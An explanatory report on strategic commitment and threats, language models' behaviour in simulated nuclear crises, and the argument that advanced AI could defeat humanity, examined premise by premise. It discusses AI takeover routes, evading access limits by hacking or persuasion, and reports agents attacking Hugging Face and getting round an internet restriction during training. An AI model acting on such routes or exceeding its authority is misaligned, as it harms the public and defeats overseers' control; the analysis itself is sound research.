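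The worse the disaster would be, the less strongly the opponent has to believe a threat for it to work. If Ben loses *D* in a crash instead of 10, he should swerve whenever he thinks the chance that Ada will go straight is above 1/*D*. That threshold is 50 percent if he loses 2 in a crash, but only 1 percent if he loses 100. Schelling used this to explain how a state could threaten a nuclear war that it would never deliberately start. He imagined two mountaineers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one could threaten the other by stepping closer to the edge, where either might slip.

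Timing is the hardest condition to control, because committing second causes the crash. The Hermès family met all four conditions. It locked up its shares for 20 years, in an arrangement that a court had publicly approved, before LVMH could reach a majority.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

States can rarely make it impossible for themselves to back down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two alternatives. **Tying hands** means doing something that will hurt the leader only if they back down, such as making a public threat that voters would be angry to see abandoned. **Sinking costs** means spending resources at the start that can't be recovered whatever happens later, as when a government mobilises troops. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signalling before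 Fearon separated them.

In the game of chicken, suppose Ada has publicly bet 12 that she won't swerve. If Ben goes straight, she would now lose 13 by swerving and only 10 by crashing, so she will go straight. If Ben swerves, she loses nothing on the bet. If she instead burns 2 before the race, all her results fall by 2, so her best response to each of Ben's moves stays the same. Burning money can work only if Ben takes it as evidence that she cares about winning, because a driver who cared less wouldn't have paid so much. By the definition used here, only tying one's hands, as the bet does, is commitment, while sinking costs, as burning money does, is a way of showing resolve.

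In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, because opponents would learn to ignore any signal that a leader unwilling to fight found worth sending. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon treated as a puzzle for his model.

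### How misjudged resolve leads to war

War destroys things both sides could have shared, so they ought to prefer almost any settlement that reflects their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side knows its own resolve better than its opponent does and has a reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Country A would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Country B would lose 40 if it is reluctant to fight, but only 10 if it is resolved. A reluctant B therefore expects 50 − 40 = 10 from war and will accept any offer above that, while a resolved B expects 50 − 10 = 40.

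A can offer slightly more than 40, which B will accept whether it is reluctant or resolved, and keep about 60. Or A can offer slightly more than 10, in which case it keeps about 90 if B is reluctant but faces a war, from which it expects 30, if B is resolved. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is reluctant, the low offer is worth about 72 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. If the war comes, any settlement giving B between 40 and 70 would have been better for both.

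Country A may have estimated the odds perfectly and reasoned without error. Country B still can't prevent the war by saying that it is resolved to fight, because a reluctant B would say so too. A more intelligent A could look for better evidence, but it can't distinguish a resolved B from a reluctant one by thinking alone if both say and do the same things. To tell them apart, A needs a signal that would require too great a sacrifice from a reluctant B.

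Fearon's article also describes a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger can't easily convince its rival that it will keep a promise not to use its strength later, so the rival may prefer to fight now. An AI whose abilities were growing would have the same trouble convincing people that it would keep a promise to stay within limits.

### When foresight is a weakness

Ada's trick works only if Ben understands it. If he were too drunk to grasp what a missing steering wheel meant, she would gain nothing by removing hers. Suppose instead that Ben can predict exactly what any opponent will do, and he races against a machine whose only rule is to go straight. He foresees that it won't swerve, so he does, and the machine beats him every time even though it can't predict anything.

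An opponent who knows that Ben predicts well therefore has a reason to become simple and stubborn. Predicting well helps Ben against the guards in the earlier example, who try to hide where they will be, but it hurts him against someone who wants to be predicted. Ben could protect himself by deciding beforehand to go straight whatever he foresees. If his opponents know this before they choose their own rule, being stubborn no longer helps them. But he has to decide before they do, and they can reason the same way about him.

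Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalises this worry. The paper concerns consequentialists, meaning agents that care only about the consequences of the options they now have, even if someone created those options maliciously. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. It therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before others do. But an agent that commits early knows little about what its opponents want or have already done. If two agents have each bound themselves to take at least 60 percent of the same thing, they can't make a deal, however clever they later become.

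Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, though he later wrote that they had stood the test of time. He was thinking of AI systems that modify themselves, which might bind themselves before they became wise. One reply is that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would be intelligent enough to avoid harmful commitments. Kokotajlo hopes so, but doesn't find it obvious, because an AI might make such commitments before it reaches that point.

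### Ways out of the race

Yudkowsky and others have proposed that a rational agent would adopt a policy of refusing to reward threats. If everyone knows that an agent never gives in, nobody gains by threatening it. The policy works best against intelligent opponents, who foresee the refusal and don't make the threat, but it leads to a crash against the machine that always goes straight.

The parties may also disagree about what counts as a threat. A seller who insists on a high price may think it is fair, while the buyer sees extortion. A refinement is to accept unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose an agent thinks an equal split of 100 is fair and the other side offers it 40. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the other side expects slightly less than 50 and would have done better to offer half. An honest disagreement about fairness still ends in a deal more than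 80 percent of the time, though both sides get nothing when it doesn't.

An agent can also try to avoid learning about the other's commitments until it has made its own. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally relied on this approach. In April 2025 a possibly fatal flaw was reported by its author, who now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

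Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's approach instead reduces the damage when commitments conflict. Suppose Ada and Ben send AI agents to drive for them, and agree to fit both cars with bumpers that reduce each owner's loss in a crash from 10 to 4. If the agents know this, they will drive more aggressively. By the earlier formula, each goes straight 25 percent of the time instead of 10 in the equilibrium without commitments, and the average result falls from −0.1 to −0.25, so the bumpers make both owners worse off. But if the owners instruct the agents to drive as they would without bumpers, neither owner can lose by fitting them, and both gain whenever there is a crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a **safe Pareto improvement**.

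It doesn't change who wins, and it requires each owner to trust that the other has given those instructions. Similarly, a policy of refusing threats deters only people who can tell that an agent has it.

### Can machines commit more credibly than people?

Unlike a person's intentions, a program can be published for others to read. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs that can read each other's code can safely cooperate in a situation where two people who distrusted each other would both cheat. Each program contains the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise don't".

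Machines can also carry out a threat after whoever made it would prefer to drop it. For example, a program can hold a deposit and automatically forfeit it if the depositor backs down. People can use such programs too, so an AI would gain an advantage only if it were quicker to set them up or more willing to rely on them.

Copies of a model share a reputation. If one copy gives way to a particular threat, observers can expect the others to do the same, so the model as a whole would have more reason to stand firm than a person who faces a threat once. Opponents who obtain a copy can also test threats on it in private until one works, as the researchers did with moves against KataGo.

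Today's AI systems have few of the advantages of a readable program. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can work out from them everything the network will do. Testing shows only how it behaved in the tests. An outsider also has to know that the weights on display are the ones in use. Secure hardware can help certify what a machine is running now, but the owner can later retrain the model, give it new instructions or replace it. A model's promise therefore lasts only as long as its owner chooses to leave the model alone. An AI that had escaped from its owner wouldn't have this problem, but its opponents would find it much harder to inspect.

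Human promises to an AI are also hard to enforce. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Breaking that promise would damage its reputation, so the company has bound itself to some extent. But a model can't enforce the promise in court or check from inside a conversation whether Anthropic is keeping it.

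### How people judge automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a threat more credible when a machine would carry it out. Their British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

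In a September 2023 study of 800 members of the public, 35 percent thought after a vague warning that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying Putin when the computer would decide, compared with 11 percent when he would.

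The description of the automated system had said outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically detectable.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with 117 members of the British parliament. On average, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent when Putin would decide and 39 percent when a computer would. Although the last two estimates were almost the same, the politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or thought that voters would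 more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine.

The gain in credibility is therefore fairly small, and it was smallest among the people who would have to decide. The scenario also favored the threatener, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its opponents of that, and they might reasonably suspect a hidden override. Explicit threats also increased the public's support for military spending, so a state that won one confrontation this way could face a better-armed opponent in the next.

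### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied how AI systems handle threats. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

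Every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then signalled what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead ended the game. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the time limit won. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed them further up the scale, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

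Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. In half of those twelve, one side won well before the deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
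| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. Once it reached nuclear levels, it usually did more than it had announced, and its opponents were slow to adjust. Gemini matched its signals only half the time and described its unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and then showed it. Opponents rated its resolve highly credible more often than Claude's or Gemini's, but they escalated because they had learned to expect that it wouldn't.

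GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then on turn 19 of 20 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two were accidents that followed extreme choices by GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

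No model used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which the models chose 45 times, about 7 percent of the time. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

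### What the 95 percent figure means

News coverage concentrated on how often the games involved nuclear strikes. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported that tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military targets, were used in 95 percent of games. Live Science's headline was *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. The King's announcement also described using these weapons as "less common" than threatening to.

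In one passage, Payne's paper gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another, it gives the same figure as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games. Tactical use was less common when counted by player. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

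But the category of tactical use includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher actions are worded as threats. In one of these, a country aims at major cities and demands surrender but does not fire. Payne mentions three cases in which a model apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If each came from a different game and no strike followed, 17 games would have had an actual strike, or 81 percent, which is still very high.

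The figure for backing down is similarly confused. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary of his own paper, says that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements. For tactical use, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, in another. On any of these counts, nuclear weapons seldom made the other side retreat.

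Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation, but this rests on the three games that models played against themselves:

| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two Claudes escalated quickly, but the two GPTs, which were equally credible, never went beyond signalling. The pair with low credibility took nuclear action first. The games show only that credibility doesn't guarantee calm, not that it accelerates conflict.

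### How much the simulation can show

The rules account for some of the aggression. A model that escalated less than its opponent lost territory, and the scoring gave no credit for lives saved. A strike on the last turn couldn't bring retaliation, so GPT-5.2's sudden change near the deadline may have been good play. The briefings also encouraged aggression. According to one, the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and according to another, it would certainly be destroyed if it didn't strike first. The models were also playing characters. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and cunning, which makes Gemini's talk of unpredictability less surprising.

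The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that the model's training, in which people reward answers they find helpful and harmless, made it reluctant to escalate until defeat was certain. An earlier wargame described by Stanford HAI gives this some support. All five models in it escalated, and the worst was the only one without such training.

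The evidence that deadlines changed how the games turned out is weaker than the win rates suggest. If deadlines had no effect, results as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The deadlines also came with particular stories, often about national survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story.

The simulation also barely tests commitment in Schelling's sense. A model could announce what it would do, but it could not remove its own options or penalise itself for backing down. According to the paper, opponents saw a signal only on the following turn, after they had already chosen their reply. The results are mostly about reputation and willingness to escalate. They don't show what these models would do if they could give up the option of backing down, or saw an opponent give it up.

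No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who co-wrote the study, as saying that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knows why.

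People use nuclear weapons in games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment by Schneider and others in which groups of officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in the computers controlling an enemy's nuclear forces. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. That is far below the 64 to 86 percent of games in which the models in Payne's game crossed the tactical threshold, but GPT-5.2 crossed it in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline. The two games differ too much for a direct comparison.

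A later project got milder results from language models by changing the set-up. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of more realistic conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and that use often stayed limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay changed too much at once to show which change mattered, but his results suggest that the escalation in Payne's games is not a fixed trait of language models.

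## The argument that advanced AI would prevail, premise by premise

In Payne's wargames, the rules gave each language model a country, an army and nuclear weapons. A real AI in conflict with humanity would have to acquire such things while people tried to stop it. The argument that a sufficiently advanced AI would succeed has four premises:

1. AI will surpass people in the abilities that decide conflicts, as well as in science and coding.
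2. A route to victory exists from the position in which the AI starts.
3. The AI will hold on to its goal, and it will either get enough attempts or need only one.
4. Human opposition will be late, divided or less resolved than the AI.

The argument assumes that someone builds an AI whose goals conflict with people's, and that the AI tries to take power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the reasons for expecting this. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues in a single step that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so by 2100, it will succeed. This is hard to deny, because if an AI tried and failed, one could always say that it hadn't been capable. The four premises spell out what being capable would require.

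They matter to governments as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. According to the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligent AI will be able to neutralise its rivals' defences easily. According to the extinction doctrine, the AI will be just as powerful, but nobody will control it. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of people's work without giving anyone that kind of power. The dominance and extinction doctrines differ on who would hold the power, but both rest on the assumption that superior intelligence brings it.

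### The abilities that decide conflicts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat intelligence as a general ability to predict the world and steer it. Natural selection produced minds that could build rockets, although it never rewarded our ancestors for building them. They argue that an AI trained on enough difficult problems would acquire skills that also work against people, since people are part of the world it has learned to predict. Ordinary language models did well at persuasion and forecasting, which gives this view some support.

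Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that solving technical problems is different from acting effectively when other agents respond. They call the second ability strategic competence, which is close to what this report calls strategic capacity. They argue that anyone who describes an AI outmanoeuvring its opponents has to explain why it would have strategic competence.

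Training might make AI better than people at conflict, but some kinds of conflict are much easier to train for than others. A computer can check a piece of code in seconds, while a strategy against a government plays out once, over years, and people still disagree afterwards about why it worked. An AI could practise in simulations, though it would learn only what their designers had put in. AI would therefore probably surpass people first at hacking and short conversations, where feedback is quick, and much later at long political struggles.

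In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes close to testing this, but it involved only a very small sacrifice.

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) tries to make the argument without assuming that AI would be more capable than humans. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Even if each copy were only as capable as a person, he argued, a population of that size bent on defeating humanity would threaten civilisation.

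Sienicki and Sienicki consider the number of copies a poor measure of capability. Copies need electricity, tools, local information and permission to act, and they may coordinate badly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how much of the copies' work would serve their own ends rather than their owners'. If 300 million copies spent 99.9 percent of their working time on their owners' tasks, the rest would still equal the work of 300,000 full-time workers. By Grace's count, a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But they also had uranium, factories and the authority of the American government.

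Grace uses the same project to argue that one exceptional mind adds little. It took years even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people discovered and built. So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to out-invent a whole society. But Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, so as a group they might be just as formidable.

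She also disputes the idea that all people are nearly equal in ability next to a superhuman AI. In chess, the gap between an amateur and a world champion is large even compared with the gap between random moves and an amateur. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. If skill in conflict develops as skill in chess did, people might have years in which AI is dangerous but still beatable. But AI has recently improved much faster than that in some fields, and the chess programs of the 1960s couldn't help write their successors.

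The evidence makes this premise likely for particular skills, such as finding weaknesses in software or persuading strangers. We don't yet know whether it holds for long contests against governments. Karnofsky's argument shows that a large enough group of AIs might prevail even if it doesn't.

### A route from the starting position

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would win. Like Robert Miles, they compare the contest to a chess game between an amateur and a far stronger player, in which anyone can predict the winner without knowing the moves. They add that a superintelligence could use discoveries that people haven't made, just as a modern army could use weapons that an army from two centuries ago could not have foreseen.

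The program that beat KataGo shows that such unknown routes can exist even against a superhuman player. But titotal's odds games showed that the chess prediction depends on the starting position. Whether an AI has a route to victory likewise depends on what it can reach, as well as how clever it is. Grace sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh every difference in money, allies, legal rights and trust.

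This is the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety. They think society should aim to limit AI systems' power rather than their capabilities. Companies can audit and monitor the systems, install automatic cut-offs, and give each system only the access its task requires. People already use these methods to control employees and software they don't fully trust.

A capable AI could get around limits on its access by hacking or persuasion. Owners also tend to widen a useful system's access over time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the limits on an AI when a company first deploys it are poor evidence of the limits that will apply later. Restricting an AI's power therefore works only as long as people keep doing it, and every exception gives the AI a better starting position.

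RAND, an American research organisation, studied the most extreme form of victory, human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains that his team set aside whether an AI would want this and asked only whether it could succeed. The team concluded that it would be very hard, though not impossible. An AI would need four things:

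- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that could bring it about;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Taking control of the world requires less than causing human extinction, because an AI that wanted to rule could leave people in place to run the power stations and wouldn't need to survive without them. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replies that loss of control would come first and that afterwards an AI would be in no hurry. If so, RAND's finding that extinction is difficult is only limited reassurance. But if an AI still needed human workers, they would have some bargaining power.

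Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would follow if AI systems acquired great power. He distinguishes three ways people might lose their own power: domination, in which AI controls what they do without any legitimate claim to do so; incapacitation, in which it deprives them of the means to build a good life; and disenfranchisement, in which it takes over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales finds that AI power could lead to each of these, but that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI. He considers the case for expecting such powerful AI speculative.

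Bales also points out that many separate AIs might have to cooperate to seize power. Whether they would cooperate depends partly on whether people could offer some of them a better deal, as Cortés did with the Aztecs' enemies. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) cites a related argument by Joshua Gans that an AI that wanted to seize everything would have to delegate the work to other AIs, and might hold back because it couldn't be sure of controlling them.

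Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a quick victory in the rivalry between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country from a rival with better AI, but not from an AI running on its own computers, because a government could not credibly threaten to bomb its own cities.

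The premise that a route exists is the hardest to judge, because its defenders can always appeal to discoveries nobody has made, and no list of obstacles can rule those out. But it is also the premise people can influence most, because they choose what an AI can reach at the start.

### Holding the goal and getting enough chances

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt. Researchers can learn from the failures of AI systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody could correct the mistake after a takeover. But if an AI tries to take over and fails, later AIs can still try, so even a small chance of success each year would add up.

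However, those later AIs may have different goals. Developers usually replace their best model within about a year, so an AI that waits for a better opportunity risks losing its chance unless it can escape or influence its successor's training. This gives it a reason to act before it is ready, and a clumsy attempt would warn people.

Grace doubts that useful AI systems would have the dangerous kind of goals. An agent that consistently does whatever best promotes a fixed aim has a reason to acquire every resource that might help. She thinks companies may prefer systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts but doesn't search for strange new ways to do it. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the firm's success by unforeseen means.

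Even an AI with a firm goal might not find world domination worth the trouble. Grace gives the example of a person who wants romance. Ruling the universe would presumably help, but it is so expensive and difficult that nobody looking for a partner considers it. Dung thinks disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of goals. Grace replies that the usefulness has to outweigh the drawbacks, which depend on how easy victory would be. An AI that could win easily would therefore be more likely to try.

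Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. The experiments on goal drift give some reason to doubt that AI agents would persist in their goals, while the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can pursue even a trivial goal much too far. Neither shows whether an AI would keep a secret goal for years. Companies are trying to build agents that stay on task for longer, so drift will probably become a weaker safeguard over time.

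### Late, divided or less resolved

A delay matters most if the AI is growing. If a hostile AI doubled its computing power every month, a government that took three months to act would face an opponent with eight times the computing power. The growth would also be hard to see. Rendall and colleagues point out that people can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and that our assessments of it are often wrong.

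Rendall and colleagues also describe what divides the opposition to AI. The belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others encourages the United States and China to race, which in turn encourages both to neglect safety. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. Whether or not it is correct, the idea that intelligence brings victory therefore helps to weaken the opposition to AI.

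Events in 2026 give some evidence of how people react to real incidents. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. On 20 September another of its agents got round a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would stop training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

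An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination of the industry's pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

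Governments were more reluctant. Trump rejected binding limits. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The United States and China did agree to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

OpenAI's decisions showed some resolve, because it lost money and time by pausing its best models and giving up a release while its rivals continued. But the company could end a pause whenever it liked, so these decisions weren't commitments. The promise to admit evaluators comes closer to one, because outsiders would notice if a company broke it. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, which gives it a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Its willingness to slow down together with its rivals is therefore weaker evidence of resolve than a pause it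 takes alone.

These were also easy cases, because the agents depended on computers their owner controlled, and nobody had to persuade a hostile government or millions of customers who relied on the agents to switch them off. Even so, OpenAI was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

The record of 2026 therefore gives more support to the claim that opposition would be late and divided than to the claim that it would lack resolve. People reacted more strongly once they had seen an AI do something alarming. Weak AI systems will probably keep making conspicuous mistakes, and each one gives people a chance to prepare. An AI with better strategic judgement would make fewer, so the warnings could stop when they would be most useful.

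### Putting numbers on the argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by breaking it into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
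| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5. The argument examined here concerns mainly the fifth row, whether AI systems that seek power would go on to defeat everyone. Changing only that figure gives:

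| Chance that power-seeking AI disempowers humanity | Overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 60% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 10.3% |

Even if AI were certain to prevail, Carlsmith's total would be only 12.8 percent. People who put the overall risk far higher than he did must also disagree with him about something else, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Doubling the chance that AI would prevail to 80 percent could have produced that increase, but so could doubling the third probability.

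By the fifth step, AI systems have already done great damage, which Carlsmith's full definition puts at over a trillion dollars. Whether a 40 percent chance of total defeat is reasonable depends on how one imagines that damage happening. It would seem high if the damage was gradual, because people would have been warned, but it might be too low if the damage came all at once during a successful takeover.

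One can use the four premises to break down the chance of defeat further. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the others before it, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four were true, close to Carlsmith's figure. At 67 percent each, the result would be 20 percent, and at 95 percent each, it would be 81 percent. Fairly small differences in how plausible someone finds each premise can therefore lead to very different conclusions.

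Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also mislead, because the premises are not independent. An AI with exceptional strategic ability would also be better at finding a route and dividing its opponents. Suppose there is an even chance that AI develops such ability, and that each premise has a 90 percent chance of holding if it does and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. Each premise then has a 65 percent chance overall, and multiplying four of these gives 18 percent. But the chance that all four hold is 34 percent, nearly twice as high.

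The AI might also win even if one of the premises is false. A sufficiently able AI could defeat people who reacted promptly and stayed united, and a mediocre one could defeat people who were slow and divided. An estimate that requires every premise to hold leaves out such cases, so it can be too low. But people asked to picture one dramatic route to disaster may forget how many things have to go right for the AI. Carlsmith's method at least shows where two people disagree.

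### What the weaker side could withhold

Even if an advanced AI could defeat people, it might not destroy them. Thompson assumes that a superintelligent AI doesn't care about people and wants something they own, such as zinc, and asks when it would trade for the zinc instead of stealing it.

If people can still punish theft, the AI trades rather than steals whenever it expects them to do so. They will punish a theft if they would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft itself. Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. This could be a serious weakness, because an AI that took a little at a time, always less than people would lose by responding, might take a great deal before anyone had a reason to react.

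Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI, their ability to leave restrains the one they live under. If there is only one AI, it can take everything now or tax people every year. Let *S* be what it gains in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gains in each later year from people who have lost the means or the reason to produce much, and *T* what it could collect each year in tax. Let *δ* be the value the AI places today on receiving one unit next year. Taxing is the better choice if

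*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* at 100, *T* at 30 and *s* at 5, the AI prefers to tax if *δ* is at least 0.74. An AI that expected to last for centuries would probably be more patient than that. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers have proposed as a way to stop them from seeking power. Both could be right, because a short-sighted AI might be less likely to start a contest but treat people worse if it was already in control.

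Even an AI with only one chance to steal might cooperate, because it can't steal what people haven't made yet. If people produced only enough to live on, an AI that wanted more would have to pay them in advance. It would do so only if it was patient enough to wait for delivery, and would otherwise ignore them.

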